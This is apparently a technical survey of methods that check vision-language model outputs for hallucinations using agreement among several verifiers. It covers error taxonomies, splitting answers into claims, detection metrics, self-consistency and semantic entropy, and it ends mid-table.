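# Checking vision-language models for hallucinations by agreement among several verifiers

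## Hallucination types and the idea of a consensus check

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and read signs or documents. The models' answers sometimes contain hallucinations, meaning content that the image contradicts or does not support. For example, a VLM may mention a dog that isn't in the picture, call a blue shirt green or count three people where there are two. The false parts of an answer usually read as fluently as the true ones, so it is hard to tell from the text alone which parts are false.

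One way to find such errors is to collect several judgements on each statement and act on how much they agree. How reliable that agreement is depends partly on what causes hallucinations, and therefore on how a VLM generates text from an image.

### From image to text

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small square patch. A connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Qwen3-VL, a widely used series of open models. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding version, the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do, and the model draws on both as it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

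Vision-language models lose detail when they compress an image into visual tokens. In Gemma 3, Google's open model series, the encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which are then averaged into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Qwen3-VL compresses less, merging four neighbouring features into one. Both methods probably preserve a coat that fills a quarter of the frame, but they may lose the lettering on a distant shop sign.

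The model generates each token from the image vectors, the user's question and the text so far. A word can rank highest because the image supports it or because it usually follows the words before it. No step in this process compares the finished sentence with the picture.

### Why the answer departs from the image

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, list weak visual evidence and expectations learned from text among the causes of hallucination. The vision encoder may lose or misclassify something in the image. The language model, usually much the larger component, may also override what the encoder got right. For example, a VLM shown a photograph of a red banana may still write "yellow banana". Similarly, a VLM shown a kitchen with a refrigerator but no microwave may answer "yes" when asked whether there is a microwave, because the two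 often appear together. Long answers make hallucination more likely, because the model's attention shifts away from the image and towards the text it has already written.

Evidence for learned expectations goes back to the captioning systems that preceded VLMs. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, compared captioning errors with the predictions of a model given only the preceding words. One system described a nonexistent fork beside a plate of broccoli, and the text-only model also predicted "fork". Systems that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors of this kind. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that about half of the objects hallucinated by four early VLMs were among the ten most frequent objects in a standard image collection.

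*FADE* (2026), a later paper, looks for the same effect inside the network. It reports that attention layers pushed towards the correct answer in both correct and hallucinated cases, while feed-forward layers in the middle-to-late part of the network pushed strongly towards it in correct cases and away from it in hallucinated ones. The comparison rests on 50 cases, only ten of them wrong, so it is suggestive at best.

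Hallucinations can come from misleading visual evidence as well as from learned expectations. For attributes such as colour and material, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) found that the signal from the image strongly predicted hallucination in all three models tested, whereas the signal from language alone did little better than chance. *DO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that varies the two influences separately, suggests that both affect hallucinations about objects. Models were less likely to deny that a visible object was present when the image was cropped tightly around it, and many open models were more likely to deny it as contextual expectations grew stronger. Closed models were less sensitive to context.

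The user's wording can also mislead a model. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which the prompt overstated a count, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when the image had three. The models often corrected the count when there were few objects, but increasingly accepted the prompt's count as the number of objects rose. This also matters for checking, because anyone who asks a VLM whether a statement is true has to put the statement in the prompt.

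### Object, attribute and relation errors

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A photograph shows a woman in a red coat to the left of a bicycle, with no umbrella in the scene. The model writes, "A woman in a blue coat, holding an umbrella, stands to the right of a bicycle."

The sentence contains one error of each type in the older of the two schemes now in use. Bai and colleagues define the types as follows:

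- An object hallucination names an object that is absent from the image, or puts a visible object in the wrong category. The umbrella is one.
- An attribute hallucination gets the object right and a property of it wrong, such as its colour, shape, material, number or action. The blue coat is one.
- A relation hallucination gets the objects and their attributes right and misstates how they stand to each other, for instance their positions or who is touching what. "To the right of" is one.

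Leaving something out does not count as hallucination. If the model had not mentioned the bicycle, its answer would only have been less complete.

The second scheme has five classes. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) created it in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* for SHEEP, a dataset of answers in which people marked the errors. Invention covers any entity, object, property or event that is not in the image. Mischaracterization covers wrong descriptions of something that is in the image. Text misreading (labelled "OCR problem" in the dataset, after optical character recognition) covers errors in reading visible writing, and miscounting covers errors in the number of visible items. The last class, "other", covers any remaining errors, and annotators were told to use it sparingly.

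The annotators applied these classes to spans of characters in the answer. They kept each span to the minimum that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. In the example, the spans would be roughly "blue", "holding an umbrella" and "right".

The two schemes cut across each other:

| Error | Older scheme | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| An umbrella that is not there | Object | Invention |
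| A taxi described as a bus | Object | Mischaracterization |
| A red coat described as blue | Attribute | Mischaracterization |
| A standing person described as sitting | Attribute | Mischaracterization |
| "Right of" for "left of" | Relation | Mischaracterization |
| Three people where there are two | Attribute | Miscounting |
| A "STOP" sign read as "SHOP" | No type of its own; attribute is nearest | Text misreading |

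None of the five classes is specific to relation errors. The annotators' guidelines place wrong spatial relations under mischaracterization, together with wrong colours, activities and object types. A check that is good at colours but very poor at telling left from right could therefore get a decent mischaracterization score that hides the weakness. For counting, the older scheme is the less detailed one, at least as Bai and colleagues draw it, because it groups counting errors with attribute errors.

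The line between invention and mischaracterization is also less clear than it looks in the table. If the woman were carrying a rolled-up newspaper, "umbrella" could be a wrong description of a real object or an object that does not exist. Mickus and colleagues found that confusing these two classes was one of the main ways annotators departed from the label an error's writer had intended. Some of a check's apparent mistakes about error type will be disagreements of this kind.

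The same guidelines also cover statements that cannot be verified from the image. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Phrases such as "it looks like" are not errors in themselves, and the annotator judges the claim they introduce.

### Verifiers and agreement

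A claim is one statement from an answer, small enough to be true or false of the image. A verifier is any model, repeated query or tool that judges a claim or a span. A consensus check flags or passes a claim depending on how much several verifiers agree.

For the umbrella, the simplest source of judgements is the model that wrote the sentence. One can ask it "Is there an umbrella in the image?" several times, perhaps in different words, and count the answers. This can be informative because the model may contradict its own caption. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows a VLM that mentioned a potted plant and a dining table in a long caption, then denied that either was there when asked short yes/no questions.

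A second source is a group of different VLMs that each judge the claim separately. The third is a set of different kinds of tools, such as an object detector, which searches an image for a named object and returns the regions where it may be, each with a score.

Real systems mix these. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check that sends a detector several equivalent queries for one object and tests whether the results fall in the same region. They did so more often for objects that were present than for absent ones. The method handles only claims about whether an object exists, so it could catch the umbrella but not the blue coat. *OmniHallu* (2026) checks a wider range of claims by splitting an answer into separate claims, passing them to specialised verifiers and combining the results. It also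 trains a single compact verifier that can abstain. When it does, the full set of specialised verifiers takes over. *VERDICT* (2026) checks the steps of a model's reasoning with three verifiers that look for different faults, and none has access to another's scores before the system combines them.

The argument for all of these is that the picture gives every verifier evidence for the correct answer, while their errors may have different causes. A smudged patch that leads one model to report an umbrella may not mislead a second model with a different encoder. But any model trained on ordinary text is likely to associate bananas with yellow, so several verifiers can agree on the same mistake.

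### Detecting, naming and correcting

Finding that "blue" is wrong, classing it as an attribute error and replacing it with "red" are separate tasks. A consensus check does the first directly. Verifiers can also do the second, which is harder, if they report an error type with each judgement. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to mark hallucinated spans and assign them to the five classes. The scores measured how closely a system's confidence in each character followed the annotators' markings, with 1 as a perfect match. The best systems averaged 0.58 across four languages for finding the errors, and 0.46 when they also had to get the class right.

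Correcting a hallucination requires information that a flag does not provide. Deleting the umbrella fixes that part of the sentence, but deleting "blue" leaves a description that is true but less detailed. To write "red" instead, a system must establish the coat's colour. The focus here is on detecting and naming hallucinations.

### Three rates

The example sentence divides into six claims: there is a woman, there is a bicycle, the woman wears a coat, the coat is blue, she is holding an umbrella, and she is to the right of the bicycle. The first three are correct and the last three hallucinated. Three rates describe how well a check does on them:

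- The detection rate is the share of hallucinated claims that the check flags. Statisticians call it recall.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinated.

Suppose one check flags only the blue coat and the umbrella. Its detection rate is 2/3, its false alarm rate is 0/3 and its precision is 2/2. A second check flags all three errors and, mistakenly, the bicycle. Its detection rate is 3/3, its false alarm rate is 1/3 and its precision is 3/4. Which check is better depends on whether a missed error is worse than a needless flag.

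No single rate is enough. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a first attempt at a verifier that showed a VLM a video frame and a claim and asked whether the image supported the claim. It flagged 0 of 40 claims, including some that the experimenters had made false on purpose, and the reasons it gave merely restated the claim. Its false alarm rate was a flawless zero, and so was its detection rate. (Precision has no value in such a case, as there are no flags to take a share of.)

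A verifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but it also flags every correct pair. In the human evaluation in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), participants judged 100 hallucinated image–sentence pairs for each model. The organisers added a tenth as many correct pairs to discourage participants from rejecting everything. They didn't score those pairs, so the evaluation gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate.

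Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% is run on 1,000 claims. If 500 are hallucinated, it flags 400 of them along with 50 correct claims, for a precision of 89%. If only 50 are hallucinated, it flags 40 of them along with 95 correct claims, and precision falls to 30%. A precision figure from a test set with many hallucinations will therefore overstate the check's precision on a model that seldom hallucinates.

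A VLM's accuracy in judging claims also varies with the type of error. Han and colleagues manually checked the answers of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open VLM, to 100 short questions. When the model answered "No", in effect flagging the claim, it was right 94% of the time about the existence of objects, 80% about attributes and 77% about relations. Its "Yes" answers on relations were right 74% of the time, so about a quarter of the relation claims it passed were false. These percentages are rough because the 100 questions were spread over three types and two answers, but the gap between objects and the other two types is wide.

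Computing any of these rates requires knowing which claims are true, and the two best-known older measures rely on reference labels for this. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are missing from the image's labels and reference captions, counting only 80 kinds of object. In the example, it would be 1/3, because the umbrella is the one missing object among woman, bicycle and umbrella. CHAIR does not check the colour or the position. POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores a model's answers to yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" against labels. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still used CHAIR, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still used POPE. A new photograph has no such labels, so a consensus check uses agreement among verifiers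 instead. Only a test on labelled examples can show how well agreement substitutes for labels.

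## Dividing an answer into claims that can be checked

A consensus check usually begins by dividing the answer into claims, so that every verifier judges the same small statement. Otherwise, three verifiers could all call the whole sentence about the woman and the bicycle false for different reasons. One might object to the coat, another to the umbrella, and the third to the side of the bicycle she is standing on.

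### Seven claims from one sentence

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, define the smallest unit as a statement that someone can check against the image and that cannot be split into smaller statements that are themselves true or false. They wrote the definition for the reverse task, checking whether a generated image matches its text prompt, but it also suits descriptions of photographs. "There is a blue coat" does not meet the definition, because a verifier's "no" could mean either that there is no coat or that the coat is another colour.

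The example sentence gives seven claims:

| No. | Claim | Type | True of the photograph? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is a woman | Object | Yes | – |
| 2 | There is a coat | Object | Yes | – |
| 3 | The coat is blue | Attribute | No | 2 |
| 4 | There is an umbrella | Object | No | – |
| 5 | The woman is holding the umbrella | Relation | No | 1, 4 |
| 6 | There is a bicycle | Object | Yes | – |
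| 7 | The woman is to the right of the bicycle | Relation | No | 1, 6 |

The earlier count of six treated "holding an umbrella" as one claim. Splitting it raises the number of false claims from three to four, although the sentence is no less accurate. Claim 5 is false only because there is no umbrella to hold.

This suggests checking that an object exists before checking anything else about it, and, if it doesn't exist, not counting the claims that depend on it as separate errors. Cho and colleagues do the first of these by linking each question to the questions that depend on it, and skipping those if the answer to the first is "no". They found that without this step, a model may answer "no" when asked whether there is a motorcycle, then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026), which deals with generating video from images, still uses question trees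 of this kind.

The second half of the rule changes the scores. A check that catches the blue coat and the wrong side of the bicycle but passes both umbrella claims has a detection rate of 2/4 if all four false claims count, and 2/3 if the umbrella counts once. A check that catches only the two umbrella claims scores 2/4 on the first count and 1/3 on the second. The two checks tie or differ by a factor of two depending on the counting rule, so any published detection rate should come with that rule.

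Some benchmarks use the opposite rule. In *FIHA* (2024), if a VLM gives the wrong answer about whether an object exists, every question about that object's attributes and relations also counts as wrong. This penalises basic errors heavily, which may suit a benchmark, but in a consensus check it would count one invented object with five described properties as six mistakes.

Skipping questions can also make the check miss real errors. If the verifiers wrongly decide there is no bicycle, none of them judges whether the woman is to the right of it. It seems safer to skip only when the vote against the object is clear.

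Grouping claims by object also shows how far a model's understanding of that object goes. *GHOST* (VS, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built this way, with 3,173 triplets that each join an object, an attribute and a relation. For a lamp, the three parts might be whether there is a lamp, whether it is red and whether it is on the table. Each part has one true statement and three false ones for the model to judge. The model loses 1 point for its first mistake among the four, 1/2 for the second, 1/4 for the third and 1/8 for the fourth. The score is 1 minus the points lost as a fraction of 1.875, the most a model can lose.

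GPT-4o, the best overall of the 20 models tested, scored 82.2% on objects, 68.9% on attributes and 56.0% on relations. *Supplementary for GHOST* points out that a model that calls everything false makes one mistake in four and scores 1 − 1/1.875, or 46.7%. Only two of the 20 models beat that figure on relations. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to keep relation claims separate from the object claims they depend on, because a verifier that correctly identifies the bicycle may still misjudge whether the woman is beside it.

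### Extraction with a language model

In practice, a language model divides the answer into claims. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) first splits an answer at its punctuation and has ChatGPT label each piece as description or analysis. "The boy is wearing a green shirt" is description, while a remark about the thrill of skateboarding is analysis, which is not checked. Nearly half the pieces in the paper's annotated answers were analysis. A second prompt turns the descriptive pieces into facts under five headings (entities, relations, colours, counts and other attributes), and a separate model checks each fact against the image.

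One example in the prompt is a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it. The extracted facts are "there is a couch", "there is a cat", "the cat is lying on the couch", "there is a red couch" and "there is a velvet couch". The last two also state that the couch exists, so they are not quite atomic by Cho and colleagues' definition. It would solve this to reword them as "the couch is red" and "the couch is velvet" and check them after "there is a couch".

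*VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate prompts to have a language model extract objects, attributes and relations. In the example, the object prompt should return woman, coat, umbrella and bicycle, because it excludes adjectives, emotions and abstractions such as "atmosphere". The attribute prompts cover counts and colours, with one version for people and their clothes, and would add one person and a blue coat. The positional prompt would add that the woman is to the right of the bicycle. *VALOR-EVAL* then matches the extracted items to lists that people wrote for each image. A consensus check without such lists can use the same extraction but has to replace the matching with votes.

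*Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of the judging with programs. It starts from detailed captions written by people, averaging 136 words, and converts each into a scene graph, a data structure that links objects to their attributes and to one another. A language model then writes questions and answers about the image, along with a short program to check each pair. For "How many puppies are in the image?", the program finds "puppy" in the graph, reads its count and compares it with the expected answer, four. About 18% of the programs failed to run and another 10% returned the wrong answer. The researchers discarded those pairs, then removed roughly half of the rest for other faults, leaving 10,600 pairs.

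These programs check only the benchmark's own questions, not a VLM's answers. To score an answer, Prabhu and colleagues had a language model extract its objects, attributes and relations, then compared these with the graph and the image. For example, "There are four labradoodle puppies" yields three claims about the puppies' presence, number and breed. When a separate language model judged the same answer against a short caption that omitted the breed, it scored the answer 1 out of 5, apparently because it could not confirm "labradoodle". Extracting the claims first would have limited that doubt to the breed.

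Prabhu and colleagues score truthfulness as the share of extracted items that the graph or image supports. This score was on average 11% too high, which they attribute mainly to the model that compares items with the image. Without that comparison, the score was 15% too low, because even a 136-word caption leaves out much of what a picture shows.

### Marking spans instead

The alternative is to give each verifier the image and the whole answer and ask it to mark the hallucinated words, as the SHEEP annotators did. This keeps each claim in context, whereas an extracted claim has to make sense on its own. The extraction prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) therefore instructs the language model to replace every pronoun with what it refers to. Even then, "the coat is blue" is ambiguous if two people in the photograph are wearing coats.

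Spans also show an editor exactly which words to change, and they largely avoid the problem of dependent claims, since "holding an umbrella" is one span. They also require fewer calls. Three verifiers can mark the example in three calls, whereas judging its seven claims separately takes 21 calls plus the extraction. Jing and colleagues counted an average of 11.3 facts per answer, which would take about 34 calls to judge separately. Putting several claims into one prompt saves calls, but a verifier's first judgement may then influence the later ones.

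Votes are much harder to compare when verifiers mark spans of text instead of judging a list of claims. One verifier may mark "blue", another "blue coat" and a third "in a blue coat". They have probably found the same error, but a program that looks for identical spans would find no agreement. Voting on each character separately is one way round this. Unmarked text is also ambiguous, because the verifier may have judged it correct or overlooked it. With a list of claims, verifiers must judge every item, so "two of three verifiers flagged this" is a meaningful count.

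Verifiers can vote on claims while the system records which words of the answer each claim came from. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that checks text against source documents and uses an extractor that copies claims word for word. The stated aim is to stop the language model from silently correcting a claim as it paraphrases. Copying also makes the claim easier to find in the original answer.

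### How extraction goes wrong

The most obvious failure is omission. *PDA* (2026), which uses claims to defend VLMs against manipulated images, extracts them from short captions using a fixed form with fields for one main subject, how many there are, one other object, the relation between the two and the type of scene. If the form holds the woman and the umbrella, it leaves out the bicycle. It also leaves out the blue coat, because it has no field for colour. The trees in *Beyond Trial-and-Error* are limited to 20 questions, while Prabhu and colleagues' long captions yielded about 41 items each. Even the seven claims above don't state that the woman is wearing the coat. If she were in a jumper and a man behind her wore a blue coat, claims 2 and 3 would both pass.

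Extraction can also change a claim. In their positional prompt, Qiu and colleagues tell the language model to replace verbs with positions, so "holding an umbrella" might become "next to an umbrella", which would also be true of a woman standing beside an umbrella stand. They designed their relative-size prompt for captions that rank objects by size, and it treats the first object mentioned as the largest when a caption gives no order. Applied to the example, it would produce the claim that the umbrella is bigger than the bicycle.

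Qualifiers are easily lost when an answer is split into claims, and losing one can change whether a claim is true. "The shelf is almost empty" may be true when "the shelf is empty" is false. It is less clear how to treat hedges such as "possibly". *IntroConformal* removes them and checks the bare assertion, much as the SHEEP guidelines do. Jing and colleagues label "which is likely a swan" as analysis and never check it. Describing a goose as "likely a swan" would therefore count as an error in the first system but not in the second. Either policy is defensible, but the people who label the test data have to follow the same policy as the system being tested.

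The wording of the question also matters. "Is the woman holding the umbrella?" assumes there is an umbrella, and VLMs often accept false details in a prompt, as the experiments with overstated counts showed. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models struggle with detailed questions containing false elements, including questions that combine several objects, attributes or relations. Asking about one claim at a time helps with these combinations. An open question such as "What colour is the coat?" avoids suggesting a colour, but someone then has to decide whether "maroon" agrees with "red".

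Finally, some statements cannot be checked against any image. Cho and colleagues' extractor turned a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure" into a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes. Verifiers limited to "yes" and "no" have to guess, so their agreement on such a question is weak evidence. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) adds a third label, "neutral", for claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts. How to treat neutral claims depends on the definition of hallucination. The SHEEP guidelines count some of them as errors, such as the beach in Thailand, so a check that discards every unverifiable claim will miss those errors.

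### Measured accuracy

The published figures for extraction are high, but they come from small samples and measure different things:

| Source | Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Pieces correctly labelled as description or analysis | 91% | 1,382 pieces |
| Jing and colleagues | Extracted facts that were not in the answer | 2% | 100 instances |
| Qiu and colleagues | Objects in the caption that the extractor found | 97–100% | Captions of 20 images |
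| Cho and colleagues | Generated questions that matched a human-written item | 92% | 30 prompts |
| Cho and colleagues | Human-written items that a question covered | 100% | 30 prompts |

For comparison, CHAIR, which uses a fixed list of objects, found 81–84% of the objects in Qiu and colleagues' test. None of the figures measures how often an extractor omits attributes or relations from a long VLM answer. Cho and colleagues' 100% comes closest, but their prompts were written for image generators, and many were a single short sentence.

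There is indirect evidence that extraction errors matter more than the 2% suggests. The correlation between Jing and colleagues' automatic scores and human ratings was 0.48. It rose to 0.58 when annotators corrected the extracted facts by removing duplicates, rewording some facts and adding missing ones. The same model did the verification in both cases.

An omitted claim is worse than a badly worded one because no verifier checks it. If extraction keeps 90% of the hallucinated claims and the vote flags 80% of those, the check detects 72% (0.9 × 0.8) of the hallucinations in the original answers. Better or additional verifiers could raise this to at most 90%. Calculating the detection rate from the extracted claims alone would give 80%, because the omitted claims are missing from the denominator. Finding them requires comparing the original answer with the list of extracted claims.

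## Questioning one model repeatedly

The cheapest verifier for a list of claims is the VLM that wrote the answer, since it is already running. The agreement among its answers to repeated questions, known as self-consistency, can serve as the vote. There are four common ways of asking again about the blue coat:

- Repeat the question with random sampling. A VLM gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. "What colour is the coat?" might then produce "blue" nine times and "red" once.
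- Reword the question, for example from "Is the woman's coat blue?" to "Is she wearing a blue coat?"
- Ask about the negation. A model that accepts "the coat is blue" should reject "the coat is not blue".
- Alter the image slightly, perhaps by rotating it a few degrees, and ask again.

An alteration to the image must preserve the facts being checked. Mirroring the example photograph puts the woman to the right of the bicycle, so a "yes" about the mirror image would not contradict a "no" about the original. Converting the photograph to greyscale would make questions about the coat's colour unanswerable.

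### What a contradiction proves

If a model gives two contradictory answers about the same image, at least one of them is wrong. *AUTOHALLUSION* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to find hallucinations without relying on labels. It edits images to mislead VLMs, for instance by pasting in an object that doesn't belong or removing one that does, and then asks about objects and their positions. The editing sometimes fails, which makes the intended answer unreliable, but a contradiction still shows that the model made an error.

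Questioning one model repeatedly can reveal two kinds of conflict. A response conflict occurs when the model's answer changes with the amount of background information in the prompt. For example, GPT-4V answered that no smartphone was visible in an image, but when the prompt mentioned that the image contained a person, it answered that the person seemed to be holding one. A local-global conflict occurs when an answer about one object contradicts the model's own caption. GPT-4V-Turbo produced conflicts in 92.5% of 200 synthetic scenes with an out-of-place object. The questions were designed to cause conflicts, so the rate for ordinary photographs may be much lower.

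When a model contradicts itself, its original claim may be correct and the later answer wrong. Suppose a model correctly describes a coat as red but gives another colour 5% of the time when asked again. If its answers vary independently, a check that flags a claim after any disagreement would wrongly flag about 40% of such claims after ten repetitions (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the share would rise with more repetitions. A better check would measure how much the answers disagree.

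### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks text-only language models for hallucinations by sampling several responses to one query and scoring their agreement. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well and to vary what it makes up. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways of scoring agreement, including similarity of meaning and whether one response logically follows from another.

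Semantic entropy, another method from work on language models, first groups the answers by meaning. "Blue" and "it's a blue coat" go into one group. It then calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. Suppose ten answers about the coat split into seven "blue", two "red" and one "purple". The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, the most that ten answers can give.

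If all ten answers are "blue", they form one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 nats. The coat in the photograph is red, so all ten answers are false, but a check that flags high entropy passes the claim as safe. Ten correct answers would have received the same score, so consistency shows only that the model's answer is stable under this kind of questioning.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. A model that answers "blue" 95% of the time gives ten identical answers in about 60% of trials. A thousand samples would almost certainly reveal the other answers, but if those were all "red", the entropy would still be only about 0.20 nats. Extra samples give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but that doesn't help if its usual answer is wrong.

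The score also depends on how the answers are grouped. If three of the seven "blue" answers had been "navy", and the check put these in a separate group, the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28 nats. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compares two ways of forming groups. The first puts two answers together if a separate language model finds that each logically implies the other. The second converts the answers into vectors and groups those that lie close together. Neither was better overall, although logical implication worked better for full sentences.

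Published versions of the formula differ too. The version in *HEDGE* weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, then applies an exponential function to each group's total. If all ten answers in the coat example had equal probability, this would turn shares of 70%, 20% and 10% into 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.06 nats, so a threshold chosen for one version would be useless for the other.

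### Distorting the image

Sampling more answers from the same image leaves the visual evidence unchanged. Using a distorted copy changes the image vectors slightly, which may change an answer that rests on weak evidence. Gautam and colleagues tested this on 451 questions about radiology images and 500 about endoscopy images of the digestive tract. For each question, a VLM gave the answer to be checked at a low temperature. In the main experiment, it then gave ten more answers at a high temperature from the original image and ten from copies distorted by small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and colour, and added noise. A language model judged whether the answer being checked was a hallucination by comparing it with a reference answer.

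They compared three scores. One was the semantic entropy of the answers from the original image. Another, RadFlag, is the share of those answers that fall outside the group containing the answer under test. With the 7/2/1 split, RadFlag is 0.3 if the answer under test is "blue" and 0.8 if it is "red", whereas semantic entropy is the same in both cases. This seems to be an advantage when judging a particular claim.

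The third score, VASE (vision-amplified semantic entropy), also uses the distorted copies. For each group of answers, it takes the group's share of the original-image answers and adds that share minus the group's share of the distorted-image answers. It then applies a softmax, which makes the results positive and sum to 1, and calculates their entropy. Suppose every answer from the original image is "blue" and every answer from the distorted copies is "red". Ordinary semantic entropy is 0. For VASE, the values for "blue" and "red" are 2 and −1, which the softmax converts to 0.95 and 0.05, giving an entropy of 0.19 nats. VASE can therefore detect some errors that the model repeats in every answer about the original image.

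Gautam and colleagues report AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the endoscopy questions, VASE with Qwen2.5-VL had the best result, 0.89. In the same configuration, semantic entropy reached 0.88 and RadFlag 0.85, so the distorted copies added little. On the radiology questions, none of the three methods exceeded 0.78 with that model.

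The choice of model made more difference than the choice of score. For Med-Gemma, a medical version of Gemma, AUC on the endoscopy questions ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.74, depending on the prompt, score and grouping. An AUC measured on one VLM is therefore weak evidence of how well the same check will work on another.

The experiment also suggests that 10 to 15 answers each from the original and distorted images are enough, since more typically raised AUC by no more than 0.02. With only one answer from the original image, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUC was 0.50. VASE reached between 0.59 and 0.75 with one answer from the original image and one from a distorted version.

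### Statements and their negations

Resampling and distorting the image may both fail to expose a model's tendency to accept whatever the prompt states, because the model can accept the same statement each time. Asking about the statement's negation can expose this tendency.

Ezzati and colleagues start with a VLM's answer to a yes/no question. A small language model turns the question into a statement and its negation. The VLM judges each as true or false with ten altered versions of the image, then with up to four rewordings of the text, which gives four groups of judgements. For each group, the method calculates the share of judgements that fit the original answer and the share of pairs of judgements that match. These eight numbers and the six differences between pairs of groups in the first share make 14 features. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of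 features indicate a hallucination.

Suppose the VLM has answered "yes" to the umbrella question. It accepts all four rewordings of "there is an umbrella", so both numbers are 1 and the claim looks safe. But it also accepts three of four rewordings of "there is no umbrella". Only its rejection of the fourth is consistent with the original "yes", so the first number for this group is 0.25. Three of the six possible pairs of answers match, so the second is 0.5. The first number is 0.75 lower for the negation than for the statement, which shows that the model's acceptance of the umbrella was weak evidence that there was one. Ezzati and colleagues found this pattern (high agreement on the statement and low agreement on the negation) among the hallucinations of InstructBLIP, an older open VLM.

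They trained and tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, AMBER and PhD, with a fifth of the questions held back for testing. The table gives its AUC and that of the best competing method, which in some cases needs access to the model's token probabilities:

| Model | AMBER: 14 features | AMBER: best competitor | PhD: 14 features | PhD: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
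| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| InternVL-4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The gains on AMBER are large, but the full method uses 30 queries per question, while the competing methods that rely on repeated answers use 10 or 11. With 10 queries, it still scored 0.82 on AMBER for Qwen2.5-VL. The paper compares this with 0.71 for the best competitor, but that score appears to come from the PhD benchmark by mistake. The corresponding AMBER score is 0.76, so the method still leads, but by 0.06 rather than 0.11.

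The negations seem to contribute, since AUC for Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER fell from 0.84 to 0.73 without them. The main drawback is that the classifier needs labelled examples, preferably similar to the questions it will be used on. For the same model, a classifier trained on AMBER scored 0.68 on PhD, compared with 0.79 for one trained on PhD. The method also handles only yes/no questions. Claims extracted from a longer answer already have the right form, but Ezzati and colleagues did not test the method on them.

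### Long captions and short questions

The consistency gap that Han and colleagues found between a VLM's captions and its short answers arises differently, because a short question removes the caption text that can draw the model's attention away from the image. An error caused by that text may disappear in the short answer, but one caused by the vision encoder probably won't.

Han and colleagues used this gap to train models, and their results are indirect evidence that the short answers are informative. They generated three captions per image, asked the same model whether each mentioned object was there, and counted the "No" answers. They then used the captions with fewer "No" answers as preferred examples in further training, along with answers to visual questions ranked in a similar way. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share of AMBER captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. The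 captions still mentioned about half of the objects they should have, so the model had not simply learned to leave objects out.

The signal was less useful for attributes and relations. When the researchers trained on captions alone, ranking the captions by object claims gave a hallucination rate of 12.5%. Adding claims about attributes and relations raised the rate to 15.2%, possibly because the short answers on these claims are less accurate. After the full training, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%, but the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.6%.

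The trained model still had trouble reading and counting. It gave the price at a parking meter as $7.23 when the meter charged $4 an hour, and it did not give a definite number of oysters in a photograph of five. A shorter question can't help much if the model can't read the sign or count the objects.

The evidence for questioning one model therefore covers some types of hallucination better than others:

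| Source | Material tested | Types covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Edited images | Objects and spatial relations; no attributes |
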